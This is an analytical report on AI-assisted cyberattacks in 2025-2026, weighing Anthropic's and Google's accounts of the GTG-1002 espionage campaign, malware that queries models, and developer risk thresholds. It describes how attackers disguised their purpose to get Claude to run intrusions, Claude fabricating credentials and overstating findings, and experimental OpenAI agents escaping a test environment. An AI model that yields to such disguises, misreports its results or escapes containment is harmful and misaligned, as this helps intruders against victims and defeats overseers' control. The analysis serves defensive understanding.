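PromptSteal was the first malware Google had seen query a model in a live operation. It was used by APT28, also called Forest Blizzard, the Russian group that had been asking about satellites and basic scripts less than two years earlier. This was a change in how the group used AI, but the model's role was modest. The malware sent it prewritten requests and ran whatever commands came back. Those commands copied files and listed system details, so a competent programmer could have written them into the malware from the start. Google didn't report what the group obtained with the malware.

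PromptFlux was the more ambitious design, since malware that keeps rewriting itself could be much harder for security software to recognise. But its author had switched off the rewriting function, and Google found that the program could not yet compromise a device or network. PromptLock was a proof of concept.

Google gave inconsistent accounts of how far attackers had got. Its full report said attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", while a short announcement from Google (2025) on the same day said they were experimenting. Both descriptions fit part of the evidence, but the table supports only a narrow version of the stronger claim, because two of these programs were in use and Google did not show that querying a model had made either more effective.

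Most of the hackers in the same report still used Gemini as an assistant. APT41, a Chinese group, asked it for help with code. A North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency had it write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. Another suspected Chinese group used it to navigate unfamiliar cloud systems. Google compared these cases to the productivity gains it had reported in January.

Two Iranian groups went further and tried to build their own tools. APT42 tried to build an agent that would answer plain-language questions about stolen or otherwise sensitive personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. TEMP.Zagros, which had relied on publicly available hacking tools, began developing its own malware with Gemini's help. Google regarded this as an advance in the group's capability. But the hackers pasted in a script containing their control server's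 address and encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

### How the hacking cases compare with the threat models

State-backed groups and experienced criminals dominated the reports up to early November 2025. One threat in Google's 2024 framework was an amateur who could disrupt critical infrastructure, but none of the reported cases involved such a person. The British ransomware seller was closest to that amateur in skill, but his known activity was making and selling software.

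Hackers used AI for more mundane tasks than the companies had feared. They had it explain published flaws, correct code, write phishing emails and sort stolen files. None of these reports describes a model finding a zero-day for an attacker or inventing a new kind of attack, as in OpenAI's Critical scenario.

The biggest change was in how independently AI worked. In 2024 people asked it questions and did the hacking themselves, whereas in the GTG-2002 case Claude Code worked inside victims' networks. This came close to OpenAI's 2023 description of a High-risk model, which could carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan, although the criminal still steered the campaign. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public on 13 November, was a stronger test of this scenario.

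AI mostly gave hackers speed, scale and better command of foreign languages. But GTG-5004 and TEMP.Zagros probably gained abilities they had lacked. GTG-2002 is the clearest example of scale, and it fits the 2018 prediction by Brundage and colleagues that AI would let each attacker take on more targets.

The documented harm was serious for the victims but typical of cybercrime and espionage. Hackers stole records, made extortion demands and apparently broke into Vietnamese institutions. No deaths or damage to physical infrastructure were reported.

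## What happened in the 2025 espionage campaign Anthropic attributed to China?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies in several countries. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the hands-on work. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of this work, and some of their criticism was justified. But if Anthropic's account is broadly accurate, an AI agent carried out most stages of a real espionage operation even though the company's own tests suggested that models couldn't yet do this reliably.

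### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, mainly from its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but didn't name the victims. It detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

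Some coverage made the campaign sound more successful than it was. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more careful articles on the case, opened by describing at least 30 breaches, when 30 was the number of targets. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent, or three to five break-ins, and noted that either good defences or the limits of the AI could explain it. Nobody knows how a human team would have fared against the same targets, so we can't judge from the rate whether Claude was better or worse than people at this work. Access to even three or four major organisations may still be very valuable to an espionage group.

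### The evidence for Chinese involvement

Anthropic didn't explain its attribution in the report. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier hackers backed by the Chinese state, and its targets matched what he thought China's Ministry of State Security would want. The users also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

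The working hours are weak evidence, since several other countries share China's time zone and an impostor could copy a Chinese official's schedule. The overlap in infrastructure is a stronger sign, but outsiders can't check it. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

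Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She told CyberScoop that the hackers could have built something in-house, and suggested that they wanted publicity as a message to Washington. But Chinese groups, including the one that spent nine months using Claude against Vietnamese targets, had used American models before without any sign of wanting publicity. GTG-1002 may have found Claude Code good at the job and thought a ban would do it little harm.

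In a later report, from September 2026, Anthropic called the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This is more cautious than "high confidence", but it was a passing mention and may not reflect a revised judgement.

### Who did what at each stage

The hackers first built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools. It gave tasks to several copies of Claude at once, kept track of the results and moved each attack from one stage to the next. The hackers disguised their purpose so that Claude would treat the work as legitimate.

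The table shows how Anthropic described the division of labour once the framework was running.

| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Entered the target and started the attack | Very little |
| Reconnaissance | Reviewed the findings | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel and looked for weak points |
| Breaking in | Approved the use of a flaw | Found the flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, then used the code once it had approval |
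| Moving through the network | Reviewed stolen passwords and authorised access to especially sensitive systems | Collected passwords and other login details and worked out what each of them opened |
| Taking data | Approved the final selection | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Used the notes to plan and hand over work | Documented the attack throughout |

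GTG-1002's operators could leave Claude to work alone for hours, whereas a person had directed the work much more closely in GTG-2002's extortion campaign earlier that year. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, compared with five to twenty minutes for the person. Claude also kept track of its progress over several days, so nobody had to reconstruct an attack after an interruption.

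The hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available software such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of their own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. Anthropic reported little custom malware or advanced work on exploiting flaws.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The case didn't fully support that conclusion. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. A group that could run common hacking tools but couldn't build such a framework still couldn't have carried out a similar attack, at least until someone else published one. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that publicly available frameworks reproduced much of the same design.

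### What do the 80 to 90 percent measure?

Anthropic described its best-known figure, the share of the work done by AI, in ways that aren't equivalent. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of "tactical" work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In its shorter post of the same title, it wrote that AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Tactical work means the individual actions in an attack, such as scanning a network or testing a password, while a whole campaign also includes choosing the targets, building the framework and using the stolen information.

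Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't publish a calculation. Measured by time, Claude's share is even larger in Anthropic's two examples, where the person spent between about 1 and 14 percent of the combined time, depending on which ends of the ranges we use. Neither measure includes the weeks or months that someone may have spent on the framework, or the work the hackers did without Claude, which Anthropic could see only in part. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access over to other teams, whose work would not appear in the estimate.

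The share of actions Claude performed is also a poor measure of how much skill it contributed. In a hypothetical attack of 1,000 actions, Claude might perform 900, of which 800 are attempts to use stolen passwords on different systems. A simple script could make those attempts. Excluding them, Claude performs 100 of the remaining 200 actions, so its share of the same attack falls from 90% to 50%. Even then, the people may have supplied most of the expertise.

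Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. This seems to mean for each target, since operators started a campaign by entering a target. If all 30 attacks had run their full course, people would have made 120 to 180 such decisions, but the true number was probably much lower because most attacks failed.

The operators' office hours also suggest some limits to the AI's independence. Claude could work unattended for hours, but GTG-1002 doesn't seem to have run it around the clock, since the logs showed little activity in the evenings or at weekends. Perhaps Claude often had to wait for somebody to approve the next step, or perhaps the operators didn't want it attacking a government agency with nobody watching.

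Anthropic also cited the attack's speed, but on 14 November, a day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" in its post to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first version had exaggerated the rate at least a hundredfold. Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing each request, so it is good evidence that the process was automated. But ordinary scanning software works much faster, so the rate isn't evidence that Claude was making difficult decisions.

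Anthropic had better evidence on this point, because Claude took in far more data than it wrote. This suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to a person. The 80 to 90 percent figure is therefore plausible as a rough share of the actions, but it is a poor guide to how much hacking ability the group needed.

### Passwords that didn't work

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had to check every result carefully, and that this was an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

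How much these errors slowed the group down depends on how hard they were to catch. The framework can easily catch a false password by trying it. A claim that a document is secret takes more work to check, because a person may have to search for the document elsewhere or know the subject well. Anthropic didn't publish an error rate or estimate how long the checks took, so we can't tell how much of the time the group saved by using AI was lost to its mistakes.

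These errors also help explain why people stayed involved. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work. Klein said that after reconnaissance, Claude did not start testing the target's defences until someone had reviewed its results. Some of the approvals may therefore have been meant to catch mistakes as much as to keep the operators in charge.

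### What security researchers objected to

The most common complaint was that outsiders couldn't check the report. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders search for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no intelligence defenders could act on. Kostas T, an information security consultant, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The technology site Digitpatrox reported that Anthropic had not answered the security news outlet BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

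Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it has agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but it does not help researchers check whether the report is right.

Jen Easterly, a former director of America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for missing details on which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Her questions are more useful than most of the criticism because the answers would show how much the attackers gained from having AI do 80 to 90 percent of the work.

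Other critics doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that experts thought the company had played down the human contribution. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, independent researchers had found that agents couldn't yet complete tasks with many steps on their own and were little better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. Beaumont wrote that the hackers weren't inventing anything new.

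The two sides agreed that the tools were common, which Anthropic had emphasised, but disagreed about whether it matters that an AI was running them. A conventional scanner looks for a fixed list of weaknesses and leaves a person to decide what to do about them. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude wrote code for the particular flaw it had found, worked out which passwords opened which systems and judged which stolen records were valuable. No older tool did all of that, but a good part of the campaign, such as scanning and trying passwords, was the kind of work that hackers had automated long before.

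Anthropic's wording made the dispute worse. Its post described a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator. Klein's description fits the evidence in the full report better.

Several critics suspected a commercial motive behind the report. The security researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff", Digitpatrox reported, although in the same post he called AI "a super boost". Anthropic did have a commercial interest. It argued in the report that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence, and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. Six weeks earlier, in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), it had promoted its newest model to security teams with praise from companies that had tried it.

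But the report was also embarrassing, since Anthropic was telling customers and governments that spies had used its product to break into major organisations before it stopped them. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the report's superlatives and ask for evidence, but not to think that it probably invented the campaign.

The House Committee on Homeland Security responded to the report by summoning Anthropic's chief executive to testify, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). That paper treats the case as proof that such attacks work, but it relies on Anthropic's own account of the campaign, and the public evidence is not strong enough to support that conclusion.

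In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a comparison of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking over the previous year. The paper reported that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. In November 2025, Anthropic had mentioned access to government agencies and major technology companies, but not to infrastructure.

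Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the user's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential harm. GTG-1002 scored 100, but it had used Claude for only 30 techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. The researchers concluded that GTG-1002 stood out because it had used an agent to link the techniques into a single operation.

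This supports both Beaumont's view that the techniques were ordinary and Anthropic's view that the automation was unusual. But all three authors work at Anthropic, and Klein had led the team behind the original report, so this is not independent confirmation. The score also counts a user's threat profile, so a group may score higher because Anthropic believes it is state-sponsored.

### Had Anthropic seen it coming?

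Anthropic had described a similar scenario in writing at least four months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed large, hard-to-detect intrusions for investigation but set no threshold, so the campaign didn't breach any limit. The campaign also didn't fully match the policy's wording, because the policy concerned sophisticated, destructive attacks, while GTG-1002 used common tools to steal information and Anthropic detected it.

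The company's expectations were more specific in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released on 29 September. It was watching for three developments:

- Groups with few resources carry out more high-consequence attacks, because AI automates most of the work.
- Low-consequence attacks, such as ransomware against small businesses, become dramatically more common.
- The most capable groups, including states, carry out more of the most advanced attacks or do more damage with them.

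GTG-1002 was apparently a state-sponsored group, but it gained mainly from automation, which Anthropic had associated with weaker attackers. The company had thought that a model would need to be very sophisticated to help state-backed groups, and that it might contribute only a small part of an attack. In this campaign, the model carried out most of the actions, and few of them were sophisticated.

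To test for these threats, Anthropic had Claude attack simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers and try to steal their most important data. Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier models on almost every measure, but in five of the networks no model obtained any critical data. Anthropic saw this as evidence of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. It also gave the model 23 challenges designed with the security company Irregular, and the model had almost no success on the hardest ones. Overall, Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 was very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations.

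By then, Anthropic had known about GTG-1002 for about two weeks. The hackers must have used an older model, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't yet available when Anthropic detected them. So a model that probably scored no better on these tests had already helped them break into real organisations.

The tests and the campaign don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests set a harder task. In the simulated networks, Claude had to complete an attack alone, while GTG-1002's operators checked its work at each stage and had built a framework to support it. Researchers had originally designed the simulated networks together with a specialised toolkit for AI attackers, but Anthropic left the toolkit out for Sonnet 4.5 because models had become more capable. Anthropic had good reason to think that such tools mattered, because by mid-2025 it had reported that general-purpose models could succeed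 in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers when they had a suitable toolkit.

A test on a single network also gives little idea of what a persistent attacker can achieve. If a model has a 15 percent chance of getting into any one target, testers may reasonably call it unreliable, but a group that tries 30 such targets can expect four or five successes. If the attempts are independent, the group has a 99 percent chance of at least one. Anthropic had recognised part of this problem in the system card, where it wrote that better supporting software and repeated attempts might bring out abilities its tests had missed.

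The timing seems to have surprised Anthropic more than the scenario did. In its November report, the company wrote that it had expected these abilities to develop, but that how quickly they had done so at scale stood out. In *Building AI for cyber defenders*, published on 3 October, it wrote that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, Claude's success rate with ten attempts had risen from 35.9 to 76.5 percent in about six months. Anthropic already knew about the campaign when it published that post, so the post was not a forecast of it.

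The documents from before September are fairer evidence, and they show that developers foresaw this kind of attack. In April 2025, OpenAI had also named the autonomy needed for a long cyberattack as a research subject. But none of these documents gave a date for such an attack, so we can only infer from the test results that Anthropic expected one to come later than it did.

### Where the campaign stands on the five points

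If Anthropic's attribution is right, the actor was broadly of a kind it had anticipated. The case doesn't support the fear that AI will suddenly make an amateur dangerous. If a small private group ran the campaign instead, Claude probably added much more to its users' abilities than Anthropic's account implies.

Claude's tasks were more mundane than those in the severe scenarios. Anthropic didn't report that Claude had found a zero-day or devised a new kind of attack, and the hackers used tools familiar to security testers.

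In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude acted more independently than AI had in any case a developer had previously published. It came close to the High level in OpenAI's 2023 framework and was further from the Critical level. People still had to approve the main steps and catch its mistakes.

AI mainly helped the group work at a larger scale. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI, though Anthropic didn't publish how many people ran the campaign or built the framework. The report doesn't show that the group gained any new ability, and state hackers were breaking into government agencies long before they had AI.

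The known harm was typical of espionage and far less severe than the frameworks' catastrophic scenarios. The group stole private data from a few important organisations, and Anthropic reported no deaths or disruption to services. The full harm is harder to judge because Anthropic did not publish how much the group took from most of its victims, and stolen secrets may cause harm years later, if at all.

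## How did AI-assisted hacking change in 2026?

In 2025 the GTG-1002 campaign stood out because an AI agent did most of the hands-on work. By late 2026 extortionists, students and a lone activist had run attacks in a similar way, and Google had caught criminals with an attack on a previously unknown flaw that AI had probably helped them find. Hackers worked faster and reached more victims, mostly through stolen passwords and unpatched software. The results still looked like ordinary crime and espionage, even as OpenAI placed new models at the two levels of its safety framework meant for severe danger.

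### What 832 banned accounts had in common

The broadest evidence comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The accounts weren't a random sample, because the researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify.

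Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About 560 accounts, or 67.3 percent, used Claude to develop malware, a category that includes custom scripts as well as finished programs. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

The researchers added the three parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them. A hypothetical user who scores 30 for threat profile, 30 for the AI's contribution and zero for harm would get 60 by addition but zero by multiplication. Multiplying would therefore miss a person who has working malware but no known victim. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

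The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The hackers' techniques changed much less than their scores did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common ones stayed much the same. Searches for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while the development of tools fell by 12 percent. This suggests that hackers were using AI somewhat more inside victims' networks.

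The study's boldest claim is that orchestration now separates high-risk hackers from low-risk ones. Orchestration means building software around a model so that it can link the stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues found that older warning signs predicted risk poorly. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a predictor. It also didn't matter whether people used a chat window or a programming agent, and 80 percent of them used Claude Code.

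These figures show that skill and breadth are poor guides to risk, but they don't show that orchestration is a good one. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has no category for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts. Their main example of it is GTG-1002. The best marker they could count was lateral movement. Accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. That gap may partly reflect how the score is calculated, since it rises with the AI's contribution and the potential harm.

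### Google's reports: a zero-day, then an automated pipeline

Google described a faster change over the same year. In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group was still reporting productivity gains in studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May, it reported the first zero-day exploit (code that takes advantage of an unknown flaw) that it believed a threat actor had developed with AI.

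Prominent criminals had planned together to use the exploit in a mass attack. The exploit let them skip the second login check on a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but they still needed a valid password. Google alerted the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

Google was highly confident that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. The code had a textbook style, with lengthy explanations and an invented severity rating. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for help with the code.

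The type of flaw supports Google's argument a little more. The developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its own login rule. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because they look for crashes and mishandled input. A language model can notice the contradiction by reading the code, but so can a careful human. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, called the case "the tip of the iceberg", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). He may be right, but in May Google had only this one example.

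The May report also covered PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that sent Gemini a description of the victim's screen and got back instructions on where to tap. It left more decisions to the model than PromptSteal, which sent prewritten requests in 2025. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Still, Google found that attackers mostly used AI for research and troubleshooting, just as other people do.

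By September Google had a case in which AI agents carried out most of an attack. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several agents there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in under six hours the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that compromised thousands of other organisations' login details. The agents followed instructions written by a person, but they managed the search for weak systems and fixed problems as they arose. Google also found a server that someone was using to manage more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets.

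Other cases in the September report were less advanced. One Chinese-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack framework, but Google saw only attempts to build it. Another experimented with a system that could send its questions to Claude, Gemini or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist said that all threat actors probably used AI in some capacity. That is a reasonable working assumption for a defender, but it isn't a measurement. Google said it had "not yet observed" anyone using a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

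In November, Google described exploit_agent, a program its analysts had found on an exposed server. The program watched for security fixes to popular web applications, worked out what each fix had repaired, then wrote exploits and ran them. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reported that Google had never before seen attackers fully automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

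"Fully automate" applies only to those two stages. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google distinguished such cases from attacks autonomous from beginning to end. The server also contained scripts for later stages, but Google's evidence doesn't show that the AI ran them without help.

NTN24 also reported Google's explanation of why AI is so useful against flaws that a vendor has already fixed. An attacker can use the fix and its accompanying notes to find the flaw, whereas searching for a zero-day means covering far more code. Suppose a company installs updates after 14 days, which kept it safe when attackers needed 20 days to turn a fix into an exploit. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 12 days, even without a new kind of attack.

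Some figures in the November report fit this explanation. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reported that published flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose only from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. A single month's jump doesn't establish a trend, and these totals include attacks that involved no AI. A more direct example is a campaign that probably used a language model and was attacking hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, became public.

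The automated tools were also easier for defenders to spot, because they generated conspicuous traffic and left recognisable traces. Many of their products didn't work either. After the vendor fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP, hundreds of supposed demonstrations of how to exploit them appeared online, most likely written by AI, and many of them failed. Hultquist himself said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods. They were going after known, unfixed problems faster and at a larger scale.

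### Anthropic's four main campaigns

Anthropic's September report gives a better idea of what happened to the victims. The table covers its four most detailed hacking cases.

| Group | Who was behind it | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Operators whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage | Mail from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records |
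| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizens' records from a government agency |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data on thousands of organisations from a software supplier |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |

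Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operators were most interested in Ukraine's government and in companies that make military drones or their parts. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations, including some that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. The number of confirmed victims is therefore lower, though Anthropic didn't give it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that the campaign hit more than 20.

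The most important change in this case was that GTG-20006 automated its response to detection. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt any tools that were detected. Hackers previously had to spend time doing this work themselves. Anthropic argued that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. It didn't publish how often the rebuilding worked or how long it took, so the practical advantage is unclear.

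AI mostly made the ShinyHunters affiliates faster. One affiliate broke into a software supplier, then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let someone into an account without a password. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, an affiliate went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

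The affiliates said they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If true, this would matter more than the stolen data, but Anthropic reported it as the hackers' claim and described no attempt to use such access.

The hacktivist's campaign is the best evidence that AI helps small actors. Acting alone, the hacktivist used stolen access keys to target European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform alone, some of which included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined the stolen material with older leaks, making tens of millions of rows in all, and put it online so that anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

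The hacktivist got into 14 of 42 targets, a success rate of one in three and about double the highest estimate for GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group. This doesn't mean the hacktivist was more skilled, because a small party's website is probably much easier to break into than a government agency or a major technology company.

Anthropic also described GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from a victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The same criminal later attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days, repeating one successful method with slight changes. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

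### Did the attackers still need skill?

Anthropic's cases support a weaker claim than its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The hacktivist and the students in GTG-10007 needed fewer colleagues than they would have a few years earlier, but they weren't beginners. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool and managed a set of agents that checked one another's findings. One of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

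There is some evidence that people used AI to carry out attacks beyond their own knowledge. Anthropic wrote that operators very often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from, and left the AI to work out what was there and how to get it. One ShinyHunters affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, yet left his own servers and passwords exposed. A professional would be less likely to make that mistake, though skilled hackers are sometimes careless too.

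Lower costs could change who gets attacked even if hackers' skills stay the same. In a hypothetical example, breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of labour and brings in $2,000 on average, so the attack loses money. If AI reduces the labour to $500, that firm and thousands like it become worth attacking. Anthropic made this argument in general terms, expecting more attacks on previously marginal targets while potential payoffs stayed largely the same.

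More autonomy didn't always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic reported, a person directed every step. An agent lets a hacker attack more victims at once, but the harm to each victim depends on what the hacker finds and decides to do with it.

### New flaws without new techniques

Anthropic wrote that none of these operations depended on "some entirely novel technique that defenders have never seen". In the same report, it said that GTG-10007 found several unknown flaws in a major security product and that GTG-50029 broke into websites through an undocumented flaw.

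The two statements are compatible if "technique" means a general method and "flaw" means one particular weakness. The hacktivist's flaw was new, but it was a timing error in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and security researchers have known about that kind of error for decades.

The word "depended" is harder to defend for the hacktivist. Anthropic called the WordPress exploit the campaign's "signature technique" for getting in, and it worked against at least four websites. Those break-ins might not have happened without the exploit, but the hacktivist got into the campaign-management platform by another route, so at least part of the campaign could have gone ahead without it.

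GTG-10007's discoveries are more impressive but less certain to have caused harm. The group had Claude repeatedly study security products and network equipment, guess at flaws, write exploits and test them on laboratory copies, even while its operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though the group confirmed only some of its findings. The group also tried to break into government organisations that used the same kinds of equipment, but Anthropic didn't report that it got into any of them using a new flaw.

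Anthropic's reassurance is only partly useful to defenders. Knowing the general method helps them spot an intruder, but they can't install a fix for a flaw the vendor hasn't heard of. Anthropic's statement concerns only new kinds of attack, whereas under OpenAI's framework a model can also reach the Critical level by exploiting zero-days.

### The cases beside the cyber thresholds

OpenAI twice raised its assessment of its models' hacking ability in 2026. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February, as High. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. These ratings describe what OpenAI thought the models might be able to do, not how people misused them. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after the period that Anthropic's report covers and near the end of the quarter that Google's November report covers, so those reports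 could have shown little about what criminals would do with it.

OpenAI's High level is the closest match to the year's cases. GTG-10007 and exploit_agent both come near one of its conditions, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. One objection is that people built the software around the models, and that exploit_agent had the vendors' fixes to guide it. Even so, the cases suggest that some models without the High label were already doing part of what it describes. Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

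Google's first framework fit exploit_agent even better. Its 2024 threshold covered opportunistic attacks, and an automated search for unpatched French websites is roughly that kind of attack. But Google dropped that wording more than a year before it reported exploit_agent.

No case matched the Critical level, which involves a model finding zero-days across many critical systems on its own. GTG-10007 fell far short of that, because it looked for zero-days in particular products, with people organising the work and a laboratory for testing. The year's most striking example of AI hacking without human direction came from a test rather than misuse. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Khaama Press reported.

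The observed harm was also far below the framework's severity bar. Anthropic said only that the ShinyHunters supplier breach affected "thousands" of customer organisations. If the number was 5,000, each would have to lose $40 million for the total to reach $200 billion. Neither Anthropic nor Google reported deaths or damage to infrastructure from the 2026 cases.

The 2026 cases fit better with OpenAI's slower scenario for the High level, in which familiar attacks multiply until defenders can't keep up. Exploits nearly doubled, which would also support that scenario if AI caused most of the increase. But published flaws nearly doubled too, and defenders were using AI to search for them. Nobody has yet separated the two effects.

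### The 2026 cases on the five points

The attackers were more varied than in 2025. They still included spies and experienced criminals, but also students and one activist working alone. This fits the 2018 forecast by Brundage and colleagues that AI would widen the range of people able to carry out attacks. The reports still described no case of a complete amateur causing a disaster.

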